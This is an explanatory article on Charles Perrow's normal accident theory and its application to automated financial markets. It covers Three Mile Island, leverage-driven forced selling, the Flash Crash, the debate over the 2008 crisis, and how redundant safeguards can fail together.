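# Normal accident theory and automated financial markets

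## What a normal accident is, and how an automated market works

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents even when capable people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He traced these accidents to the structure of the system, in which parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow wrote mostly about nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships. The risk manager Richard Bookstaber and others later applied the theory to financial markets, where software now places most orders.

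The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that sent water to one reactor's steam generators stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Both backup water lines were also out of service, according to the commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators thought it was shut. Readings on other gauges led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated, and part of it melted. The small release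 of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

A government commission asked Perrow to help investigate the Three Mile Island accident, although he had never thought about industrial accidents before, as he told IEEE Spectrum for *A Career That's No Accident*. The reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, blamed the operators. It said that one valve had failed, that the plant had the means to cope, and that the staff had not followed procedure. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He wrote that several pieces of equipment had failed, that the design hid the valve's true position, and that the operators had done what at least some experts had recommended months earlier. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Ohio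 University's review of *Normal Accidents* places all four within the first thirteen seconds.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's 1981 article still uses "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as synonyms. The book distinguishes them, and the theory depends on that distinction.

A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that are hard to see or understand at the time. Perrow's entry lists eight characteristics of such systems. Parts are close together. Several parts depend on one shared part, so its failure disables them all (a common-cause failure). Subsystems interlock, substitutes are scarce, and feedback loops connect later steps to earlier ones. Controls serve several purposes and affect each other, operators get their information indirectly, and nobody fully understands the process. A chemical plant that uses waste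 heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has a feedback loop. The valve light at Three Mile Island gave indirect information because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

Perrow's book shows how closeness, which sounds like the most harmless item on the list, can contribute to an accident. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was travelling up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash was where an oil tank met the pump room, and oil reached the engine room by a path no designer had planned. It seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

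Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, in which a step affects the step after it in an order that people expect or can at least see. He counts building fighter aircraft as linear even though it is complicated, and universities as complex even though they need no advanced machinery. He also warns that linear interactions predominate in every system, including nuclear plants, so linear and complex systems differ in degree.

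A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, only one method leads to the result, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers, substitutes and redundancy (duplicate parts that take over when the first ones fail) exist only where a designer included them beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise. Some improvising is possible even in a tightly coupled plant. To cool the core at Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps that were not designed for that purpose. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

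A normal accident requires both complexity and tight coupling. Wallace and Briggle, in an encyclopedia article also titled *Normal Accidents*, point out that failures may interact in unexpected ways and still do little harm if people have time to sort them out. Tight coupling gives operators less time to understand problems that complexity already makes slower to work out.

Perrow therefore plotted the two properties against each other on a chart with four cells. He placed about two dozen kinds of system on it, including these four.

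| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers can see what is happening but may be unable to stop it, because the failure brings down the next part. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and workers can stop the line. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Of these examples, only the nuclear plant combines hidden interactions with a process that cannot be delayed. Perrow argued that this combination requires two kinds of control that an organization can hardly exercise at once. Fast, fixed processes need control from the top, where someone can see the whole system, while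 unexpected interactions need decisions by the people nearest the trouble, because only they can make sense of it.

A system's place on the chart can change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft apart. A system can also become more tightly coupled within hours. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, hurrying to catch a tide, took his tanker through the Scilly Islands at full speed, which brought it closer to hazards and used up the slack that might have saved it.

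Perrow rated the systems by judgement. He gave no unit for complexity and no threshold for tight coupling, so people who accept the theory can still disagree about where a given system belongs.

### What "normal" means

A normal accident, or system accident, arises from the unexpected interaction of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow contrasts it with the component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail in a foreseen sequence. The distinction does not depend on the number of failed parts or the size of the disaster. A collapsing dam may lose many parts in an order that any engineer could predict. At Seveso, Italy, in 1976, a chemical reactor exploded and spread dioxin over the neighbouring community, and Perrow calls this a component failure accident because the company was well aware of the danger. Component failure accidents are far more common than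 normal accidents and, in his view, preventable.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, not because they happen often. He remarked that death is also normal, though each person dies only once. Normal accidents are rare because several small failures have to coincide in a particular way. But Perrow thought that better training, better equipment or more safeguards could not reduce the chance to zero in a system of this type, and that safeguards could even cause accidents.

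Real accidents are harder to sort into the two classes than the definitions suggest. In his entry, Perrow says that the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* was not truly a system accident, because large and avoidable mistakes led to it, but Wallace and Briggle cite it as confirmation of his theory. Any count of normal accidents therefore depends on whose view is used.

### The path of a sell order

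Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares priced at about $40 each. If it offered them all at once, other traders would notice and offer less. The fund or its broker therefore uses a trading program that splits the order into slices. Donald MacKenzie, writing in the *London Review of Books* (2011), describes a common type that measures how many shares changed hands in the last minute and sends a slice in proportion. If the program is set to 10 per cent and the market trades 20,000 shares a minute, it sells 2,000 shares a minute and finishes in a little over four hours. If trading volume doubles, the program sells twice as fast, regardless of the price, unless someone has also set a price limit.

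Before a slice leaves the firm, another program checks it against preset limits and blocks it if it breaks one. These limits usually cover the size of the order, how far its price is from the current market price, and how much the firm may have at risk in total. Regulators require much of this. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* explains that investment firms must comply with order limits, test and monitor their programs continuously, and be able to pause trading immediately in an emergency.

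The slice then reaches the exchange, which is now a warehouse of computers. The New York Stock Exchange's computers are in Mahwah, New Jersey, some 30 miles from the old trading floor. The exchange keeps an order book, an electronic list of standing offers to buy and sell, and a program called a matching engine pairs them. Suppose the best standing offers to buy are for 300 shares at $40.00, 500 at $39.99 and 2,000 at $39.98. A market order is an instruction to sell at the best price available. One for 2,000 shares fills the first two offers and 1,200 shares of the third. The fund receives about $39.986 a share on average, and the best remaining offer to buy is two cents lower than before. Liquidity is how easily something can be sold at once without moving its price much. If the book had held only 50 shares at each price, the same order would have pushed the price down much further.

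Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that continuously quote one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and earn the difference. Human market makers sometimes charged a difference of 25 cents a share in the early 1990s; by 2011 programs had often brought it down to one cent. A market maker that has just bought from the pension fund holds shares it does not want to keep, so its program lowers its quotes or sells the shares within a fraction of a second. Some market makers hold a licence from the exchange and have a contractual duty to keep quoting. Other fast traders behave in much the same way on an ordinary day but have no such duty and may leave whenever they like, a distinction that *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* emphasizes.

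Data about the sale reaches traders by two routes. In the United States, a public feed combines prices from all the exchanges and shows the best offers. Each exchange also sells a direct private feed, which carries more detail and arrives sooner because it doesn't have to be combined with other data first. Firms that care about the time difference rent space for their machines beside the matching engine, at up to $10,000 a month for a single rack in 2011. As a result, two programs can briefly be working from different information about the same market.

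The company's shares also trade in many other places. MacKenzie counted about 50 venues for US shares in 2011, which are linked by brokers and arbitrage programs. Brokers have to look for the best price across venues, so orders move to wherever the price is better. Arbitrage programs profit from price differences between related assets by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high until the gap closes. Some compare prices across venues, and others compare shares with index futures, which are contracts that track the price of a whole basket of shares. US index futures trade mainly in Chicago, so a large sale in New Jersey can move prices 800 miles away.

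### Falling prices, borrowed money and the stopping rules

Leverage is the ratio of a trader's assets to the trader's own capital, with borrowed money funding the rest of the assets. A trader with $10 million of capital and $50 million of shares has a leverage of 5, and each 1 per cent fall in the shares costs 5 per cent of the capital. If the shares fall 4 per cent, they are worth $48 million and the capital shrinks to $8 million, so leverage rises to 6 even though the trader has bought nothing more. The lender may then make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral at short notice. A trader with no spare cash has to sell, and returning to a leverage of 5 means selling $8 million of shares into a market that is already falling.

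A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Investors use it to limit their losses, but the sale may push the price down to the level that triggers another investor's stop-loss order, adding to the selling.

Exchanges and firms have separate ways to halt trading. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast, and it applies to everyone who trades at the venue. In 2010, Globex, the Chicago exchange's electronic platform for index futures, had a rule of this sort that imposed five-second pauses and was aimed particularly at chains of stop-loss orders. A kill switch cancels a single firm's outstanding orders and stops its trading. MacKenzie describes the version on traders' screens as, in effect, a large red stop button, and adds that firms often program their systems to stop automatically after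 unusually large price moves. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades already made, so the firm is left with any position those trades created.

### How fast machines and people react

The times involved differ by several orders of magnitude. These are MacKenzie's figures, from 2010 and 2011, and trading hardware has become faster since.

| Event | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| A London trading platform processes an order, at its fastest | 0.124 |
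| Light covers the distance from Chicago to the New York exchange's computers | 4 |
| A message makes the same trip by the fastest optical fibre | 16 |
| A person reacts to a sudden sound | 140 |
| Globex pauses trading | 5,000 |

Even a person's reaction to a sound, the simplest reaction there is, takes more than 1,100 times as long as the processing of an order. Reading a screen, working out what has gone wrong and choosing a response takes seconds at best and often minutes. The economists Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar, whose work MacKenzie reports, examined trading data from 2007 and 2008 millisecond by millisecond. They found about 300 times the usual activity in the first millisecond after an order arrived, traded or disappeared. Nearly all of that activity was over before a person could have noticed the first change.

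## How the theory was applied to finance

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts banking and financial systems among those his theory covers, but he does not analyze a market crash. Richard Bookstaber does so in his book *A Demon of Our Own Design* (2007). He worked at Morgan Stanley during the stock market crash of October 1987 and oversaw risk at Salomon Brothers in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated private fund that often trades with borrowed money. Bookstaber says he played a small part in both the 1987 crash and LTCM's failure.

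The book's opening chapter, which VPM published as *The Paradox of Market Risk*, presents a puzzle. US output was varying from year to year only half as much as fifty years earlier, which should have made markets calmer, yet market crises had become more frequent and more severe. Bookstaber concluded that the danger came from the structure of the markets, particularly from changes that most people regard as progress, such as faster trading, closer links between countries and a wide choice of derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a bond. The recession that began soon afterwards ended the calm in the wider economy and made the puzzle less striking, but the argument about structure does not depend on the puzzle.

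Bookstaber repeated the argument in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 2007. He wrote that the main threats to the financial system came from complexity and tight coupling. The magazine Multinational Monitor reprinted the testimony as *Fighting Demons* (2008).

### Complexity from derivatives, tight coupling from debt

Bookstaber uses "complexity" to mean that an event can spread in nonlinear and unanticipated ways. He gives two reasons why derivatives add complexity, and the first is the way they pay out. For example, an option to buy a share for $100 that expires today is still worth nothing if the share rises from $90 to $91. If the share rises from $101 to $102, the option doubles in value, from $1 to $2. The effect of a one-dollar move on the option's value therefore depends on the share's starting price.

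The second reason is that derivatives and similar products connect markets that previously had little to do with each other. Bookstaber's example is the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of loans and bonds whose income the issuer divides among investors. Many pools held subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) alongside other mortgages and company bonds. When the subprime loans went bad, investors who wanted to reduce their risk treated everything in the pool as one package. The bonds of a sound energy company could then fall in value along with the mortgages, even though nothing had happened to the company.

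Only the second reason fits Perrow's definition well. The contract specifies an option's payoff and anyone can calculate it, so a nonlinear payoff is not in itself an unplanned or hidden interaction. A CDO is much closer to the shared part on Perrow's list, whose failure affects everything that depends on it. Someone who owned only the energy company's bonds had little chance of seeing the connection beforehand.

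Bookstaber uses the term "tight coupling" in much the same sense as Perrow. His examples include baking bread as well as launching a space shuttle, so tight coupling is not dangerous in itself. In markets, he attributes it to trading that mechanically follows price changes.

In the 1980s, large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. A computer program sold shares or index futures as prices fell, to keep the portfolio's value above a chosen floor. In a simple version, an investor with $100 million and a floor of $80 million has a cushion of $20 million and keeps three times that, $60 million, in shares. If shares fall 10 per cent, the portfolio is worth $94 million and the cushion is $14 million, so the investor can now hold only $42 million in shares. The investor still has $54 million in shares and must sell $12 million into a falling market. If many investors follow similar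 rules, their sales lower the price and trigger more sales. Bookstaber blames this cycle for the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost more than 20 per cent in a day. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no estimate in his testimony of how much of the fall it explains.

Debt can produce the same cycle without any program, because margin calls force leveraged funds to sell as prices fall. Bookstaber considers this the more common cause and says it destroyed LTCM.

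LTCM is also his main example of trouble spreading from one market to another. Russia's default on its debt was the trigger, but he told the committee that LTCM had "virtually no exposure in Russia", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Systemic Risk* (2008). He gave no figures for the fund's holdings. He said that selling becomes hard in a market under stress, so funds that need cash sell whatever else they own. Those sales lower prices in a previously healthy market, which forces other leveraged funds with holdings there to sell too.

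In this account, leverage therefore tightens coupling by removing the time to intervene, and adds complexity by creating connections that nobody planned. Perrow charted complexity and coupling on separate axes, and his advice to reduce one or the other assumes that an engineer can change them separately. In a heavily leveraged market, they may rise and fall together.

Bookstaber acknowledged how little anyone could verify. In early August 2007, many hedge funds that traded shares by mathematical rules suffered large losses within a few days, in some cases more than 30 per cent. They held no subprime mortgages and had hedged carefully against most market risks. He suspected that high leverage and the trouble in mortgage markets were responsible, but he could not show it, because no regulator had the funds' positions or knew how much they had borrowed. He compared this to investigating an air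 crash without flight recorders or access to the site. Nobody could reconstruct the crises on which he based his argument second by second, as investigators had done with the failures at Three Mile Island.

### When forced selling dies out and when it grows

When prices fall, leverage can force a fund to sell, which can lower prices further. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of bonds on $10 million of capital, a leverage of 10, which is the most its lenders allow. If the price falls 1 per cent, the bonds are worth $99 million and the capital drops to $9 million. That supports only $90 million of bonds, so the fund sells $9 million. If this sale lowers the price by another 0.5 per cent, the remaining bonds lose $0.45 million and the fund has to sell another $4.05 million. If the effect on the price is proportional to the size of the sale, the price drops by a further 0.23 per cent. Each fall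 is about half the one before or slightly less, and together they total about 1.9 per cent, nearly twice the original fall.

If the fund instead holds the same $100 million of bonds on capital of $5 million, its leverage is 20. A 1 per cent fall in the price leaves capital of $4 million, which supports $80 million of bonds at that leverage. The fund has to sell $19 million of bonds, and this lowers the price by about 1.06 per cent, which is more than the original shock.

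| After an initial fall of 1% | Leverage 10 | Leverage 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First forced sale | $9.0 million | $19.0 million |
| Price fall from that sale | 0.50% | 1.06% |
| Second forced sale | $4.1 million | $16.0 million |
| Price fall from that sale | 0.23% | 0.89% |
| Third forced sale | $1.7 million | $10.7 million |
| Price fall from that sale | 0.10% | 0.59% |
| Total fall, including the first 1% | about 1.9% | about 4.1% |
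| Capital left | $8.2 million | $2.0 million |

The general rule is short. After a price fall, the fund must sell

holdings × price fall × (leverage − 1).

Multiplying by the price impact of each dollar sold gives the next price fall. The ratio of one fall to the previous one is therefore

price impact per dollar × holdings × (leverage − 1).

With these numbers, the ratio starts at 0.5 for a leverage of 10 and 1.06 for a leverage of 20, and it equals 1 at a leverage of 19. The price falls shrink from the start if leverage is below 19, but above 19 they grow at first and stop only because the fund has less and less left to sell. At a leverage of 20, the fund has sold more than half its bonds and lost about 60 per cent of its capital by the time the selling ends. The portfolio insurance rule has the same form, with its multiple of three in place of leverage, so the $12 million sale equals $60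 million × 10 per cent × (3 − 1).

The size of the holdings matters as much as the leverage. If two funds each hold $100 million of the same bonds at a leverage of 10, the 1 per cent fall makes them sell $18 million between them, and the price drops by another 1 per cent. This happens even though neither fund has borrowed more, and the two may not know about each other. A regulator who checked each fund's leverage separately would miss the danger, which is why Bookstaber stressed the need to know who owns each asset and what else they own.

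A fund that borrows less than its lenders allow has slack, which breaks the loop of falling prices and forced sales. If lenders allowed leverage of 15 and the fund normally ran at 10, the price of its assets could fall by about 3.6 per cent before it had to sell anything. Bookstaber says that competition pushes managers to use up this slack, because a manager who borrows less may miss the fund's target return and lose business.

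The example's least realistic assumption is its fixed price impact. In an ordinary market a lower price attracts buyers, so each sale may move the price less than the last, while in a panic buyers withdraw and each sale may move it more. The arithmetic shows how leverage can turn a small loss into a large one, but whether it does on a given day depends on how many buyers remain.

### Remedies, and a doubtful claim about 1987

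Bookstaber asked Congress to limit leverage and slow the introduction of new financial products. He warned that adding regulation to an unreformed market could make it even more complex. He also wanted a public body to collect data on positions, and a pool of public money to buy the assets of failing firms without rescuing the firms. The hedge fund Citadel had similarly bought the assets of two failed funds, Amaranth and Sowood.

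Bookstaber's other proposal was that regulators should be able to use circuit breakers in a crisis. As evidence, he said they had stemmed the computer-driven selling in 1987. That seems wrong if he meant the market-wide rules now called circuit breakers, because exchanges appear to have adopted them only after the crash. Cliff and Northrop, in *The global financial markets*, a review for the UK government, write that the London Stock Exchange first adopted them shortly after it. Bookstaber may have meant some improvised halt, since he uses the term loosely. He also applies it to the Federal Reserve's action in 1998, when it brought banks together to stop the demands for sales from LTCM. But he does not identify the device that worked in 1987, so a regulator can learn little from the case about whether a preset halt would work.

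Other witnesses at the hearing disagreed about whether links between firms are dangerous at all. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor, told the House Committee on Financial Services that hedge funds spread risk among many holders, which lowers the risk to the whole system. He warned that limits on leverage could be expensive and hold back innovation. The journalist Robert Kuttner replied that hedge funds often bet in the same direction. In terms of the two-fund example, dividing $100 million of bonds among many holders reduces the danger if their situations differ, but if they all have the same leverage limit, they will sell together, as a single large fund would.

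Reviewers had doubts about the remedies too. Fridson (2017), in a review also titled *A Demon of Our Own Design*, admired the book but asked who would be wise enough to decide which innovations to discard, and how anyone could make global firms obey when new products earn them their highest margins. Giberson, in *Bookstaber on the Perils of Financial Innovation*, was not persuaded by the argument about normal accidents and tight coupling. He also pointed out that the book explains why regulating hedge funds would be futile, which is hard to reconcile with the request for leverage limits in the testimony. Bookstaber conceded to Congress that politics might make his approach impractical.

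### The machinery of trading

Bookstaber wrote mainly about financial products and debt. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, others argued that trading systems themselves had become complex and tightly coupled.

In the London Review of Books, MacKenzie illustrated the argument about coupling with a five-second pause in trading on the Chicago exchange's futures platform during the crash. He remarked that it takes him five seconds to blow his nose, but a trading professional wrote on an industry forum that the pause had given people ample time to consider their positions, and none of the five people who commented disagreed.

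He also described a source of slack that markets had lost, which in Perrow's terms was a buffer. On the old trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange, official market makers called specialists could see the full list of waiting orders, which other traders could not. In return, they had to keep trading going by buying with their own money when sellers outnumbered buyers. The buffer was imperfect because specialists sometimes abused their position. Anyone can now pay to see the waiting orders, and official market makers have fewer privileges and duties.

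MacKenzie was more cautious about complexity, which he called "at least moderate". Trading on one exchange is simple enough for a program to recognize a dangerous pattern and stop it. The complexity comes from arbitrage programs and the rules on finding the best price, which link the exchanges to one another. He quoted Steve Wunsch, a pioneer of electronic exchanges, who thought US share trading had become so complex that nobody could predict the effect of adding something new, however carefully they checked it.

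Perrow's dilemma, that tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for local decisions, applies to automated markets. An exchange can halt its own trading within milliseconds, but it sees only part of the market. A trading firm understands its own program but not the programs it is trading against. US rules allow an exchange to stop relying on another exchange's prices when they look faulty. This is sensible for that exchange, but it removes one of the links that keep prices consistent across the market. A central authority with power over every venue could act on all of them at once, provided it could work out in time what was happening.

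The limited data MacKenzie knew of suggested that automated trading, if anything, reduced price swings, and most research found that it made trading cheaper. He did not conclude that automation had made markets more dangerous, and he wrote that nobody had tested Perrow's theory very systematically, let alone proved it.

Cliff and Northrop called the global market a "system of systems", in which firms and exchanges build and manage their systems independently and nobody designs the whole. Such a system can fail even when each part does what its owner intended. They described the Flash Crash as a "normal failure" of this kind of system.

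Cliff and Northrop also gave a second explanation, which is not obviously compatible with the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA and its contractor had known about the faulty seals for years. Each flight that survived made the fault seem more acceptable, a process she called normalization of deviance. Cliff and Northrop argue that something similar happened in markets. Traders had seen very fast price changes and knew they could lead to a crash. In 2008, an influential industry report proposed circuit breakers for US markets, but the proposal met resistance until May 2010.

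If that is right, people had foreseen the danger and chosen not to act on it, which makes the Flash Crash more like a component failure accident. Cliff and Northrop list *Challenger* among normal accidents "in Perrow's terms", although Perrow excluded it.

They proposed a large computer simulation of the markets, comparable in scale to a national weather service, to search for dangerous combinations of events before they occurred. Its operators would run the model thousands of times with small variations to estimate how often each outcome came up. The best precedent they found was a model of Nasdaq that Darley and Outkin built before the exchange cut its smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent in 2001. Darley and Outkin made six main predictions, and events largely supported five of them. The sixth set an upper limit on growth in trading volume, which volume had not reached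 when they published their results. This is a respectable record, but their model dealt with a known change to a single exchange. A simulation of the whole market would have to find accidents that nobody has thought of, with human and machine traders who change their behaviour as they learn.

### The dispute over 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 was the largest event to which the theory could be applied. According to Cliff and Northrop, the investment bank Bear Stearns reported losses on funds tied to subprime mortgages in July 2007, and financial firms everywhere began to reassess how far they could trust each other to pay. The British bank Northern Rock suffered a run. The US government later rescued the insurer AIG and two mortgage giants, but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail.

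Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treat the crisis as a normal accident. The component failure was an unusually large number of borrowers defaulting on their mortgages, at a time when interest rates were low and government policy encouraged lending to less creditworthy households. In a complex and tightly coupled financial sector, the defaults set off interactions that bankers and officials were poorly equipped to control. They also say wrongdoing played a part in the system's design and in how the crisis unfolded.

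Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejected the use of his own theory to explain the financial meltdown. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that key people caused the meltdown, knowing that they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks. Complexity and tight coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". He was equally critical of sociologists who blamed shared beliefs and ideologies, because in his view financial elites had shaped those beliefs to serve themselves. His evidence, which he called anecdotal, was a decade of deregulation, the conduct of particular firms and officials, and the many warnings they had received.

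This was consistent with what Perrow had written before the crisis. In the typical system accident, according to *Accidents, Normal*, "no one did anything seriously wrong". The entry also explains why companies fail to prevent avoidable accidents, and gives an example from finance. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It cut back its inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept risky buildings. More fires and explosions followed, but the currency profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the harm. Perrow similarly explained the 2008 crisis as a case of people profiting from a risk and leaving others to bear it.

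It is hard to settle how much the key people knew. At the October 2007 hearing, the committee's chairman, Barney Frank, said that the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and their British counterpart had all been surprised by how far the mortgage trouble spread. People had told him that they saw it coming, but when he asked for letters in which they had warned someone, he received none. This supports Palmer and Maher's account of the interactions. It does not refute Perrow, who wrote with three more years of evidence and whose main charge is against people inside the firms. A banker can know that a loan is reckless without foreseeing which distant market will suffer when it fails.

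The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a normal accident. Perrow's theory identifies what makes a system prone to normal accidents, but it also describes these accidents as, among other things, free of serious wrongdoing. Palmer and Maher rely on the structure of the system, while Perrow gives priority to the conduct of the people in it. Few financial crises will qualify if serious misconduct rules them out, because after most crises an investigator can find someone who knew their conduct was wrong. Without that exclusion, almost any large loss in a complex and tightly coupled market can count as support for the theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, include narrow definitions and ambiguity about key concepts among the limitations they find in the two schools of thought, and the argument over 2008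 illustrates both.

The 2008 crisis could not have tested the theory's central claim, that serious accidents happen in complex, tightly coupled systems even when people run them well. Evidence for that claim would have to come from a market where firms behaved carefully and had an accident anyway. In 2008 the market had both a dangerous structure and reckless conduct, and no comparison separates their effects. The crisis is good evidence that tight coupling makes losses spread, which Perrow accepts, but weak evidence that it would have happened even if firms had been careful.

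The two sides disagree less about what to do. Schneiberg and Bartley (2010), in *Regulating or redesigning finance*, describe two approaches. The first accepts markets as they are and gives regulators and rating agencies better ways to estimate complex risks and to cope with uncertainty that nobody can estimate. In the second, regulators would change the markets by first simplifying financial products and the links between them, and then building up separate parts of the financial sector that work on different principles, such as community banks, credit unions and public institutions.

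That second step is a form of redundancy meant to avoid common-cause failure. A credit union that lends to its own members and keeps the loans should not have to sell bonds because a hedge fund does, so it can go on lending when other firms can't. The protection would disappear if the credit unions also bought the popular bonds. Palmer and Maher likewise want less complexity and looser coupling, though they expect powerful interests to resist. Even on Perrow's account, a simpler market would help, because reckless people would find it harder to hide what they were doing and their failures wouldn't spread as far. But he would presumably consider that reform incomplete if the same people kept the same incentives.

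### What an argument by analogy can establish

Much of this work argues by analogy from one kind of system to another. *Regulating Complexity in Financial Markets* openly proposes borrowing methods from engineering because complex markets resemble complex engineering systems and fail in similar ways. This kind of argument can suggest where to look for risks. It led Bookstaber to ask about slack and hidden links when most discussion of risk concerned the quality of individual investments. It can also show that an accident is possible without any single large error.

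Comparing markets with industrial systems such as nuclear reactors cannot show how often normal accidents will happen in markets, or whether a particular market is complex and tightly coupled enough to have them. It also cannot show that a remedy will carry over, because the systems differ in ways that affect the outcome. A share that becomes cheap may attract buyers, but an overheating reactor has no similar way to correct itself. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, whereas a core meltdown cannot be reversed. On the other hand, traders study each other's programs and change their own in response, so a market may behave differently next year even if no regulator or exchange has altered it.

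Loose comparisons can also introduce errors. Bookstaber told Congress that a pressure-release valve at Three Mile Island had been "clogged", when in fact it had stuck open. This doesn't weaken his argument, because the case for tight coupling in markets does not depend on reactors. It rests on forced selling, a financial mechanism, and a regulator with data on holdings, leverage and price impact could estimate how close a market is to the point where price falls start to grow. Neither Bookstaber nor MacKenzie offers a way to measure complexity, and that half of the theory still relies mostly on the comparison with nuclear plants.

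## Why a safeguard can raise or lower the risk

Perrow's claim that safeguards can cause accidents follows from his account of complexity. A safeguard is one more part that can fail, and it has to connect to whatever it protects. It therefore creates new ways for parts to affect one another and gives operators more to understand when something goes wrong. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device, according to *Accidents, Normal*. Downer (2010) reports in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that a light in the control room should have shown the operators that the backup water valves were shut, but a tag hanging from a switch above covered it.

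Backups complicate a system because something has to decide when they take over. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control system, plus software to manage the pair. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the managing software, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Backing up the managing software would not have helped much because, as Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option*, two managing programs would need a third to choose between them, and so on without end. At some level, a single part has to work without a backup.

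Examples like these show that safeguards can introduce faults, but not that they do more harm than good, because nobody has counted the accidents the same devices prevented. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking how many other plants ran safely under the same conditions.

### Backups that fail together

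The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began posting more guards at its nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his reasons at length: an extra part can disable the parts it backs up, people can relax because a backup exists, and organizations can use the added protection to justify doing something more dangerous.

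The usual argument for redundancy relies on multiplying failure probabilities. If a safety device fails on 1 per cent of the occasions when a plant needs it, two devices that fail independently will both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those occasions, or 0.01 per cent. But if a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, both will fail from shared causes alone on 0.1 per cent of occasions. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each device, will coincide by chance on another 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the rate for independent devices.

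| Devices | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

A third device cuts the risk a hundredfold in the middle column and hardly at all in the right-hand one.

Engineers depend on the multiplication because they have no other way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Downer explains that the US aviation regulator expects each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, longer than any laboratory test could run. Testing how often two parts fail at the same time would also take too long. The shared tenth, the most important figure in the example, is therefore also the hardest to measure. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) had already reported general difficulty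 with such estimates.

In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. The industry had considered a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended below the ash. In June 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to a backup running the same software, which shut down within milliseconds for the same reason, and the rocket broke up.

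Building the backup differently from the original helps. Downer reports experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical copies, though less safe than full independence would predict. Engineers with similar training tend to make similar choices, and different designs still face the same conditions, such as volcanic ash in flight.

A shared cause can make a spare useless but not harmful, and the risk never rises in either column of the table. For the risk to rise, the spare's own failure has to damage something else. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, draws this distinction between failures with a common external cause and failures that cascade from one part to another. A failure of the second kind occurred in July 1989, when an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, each of which was a backup for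 the others.

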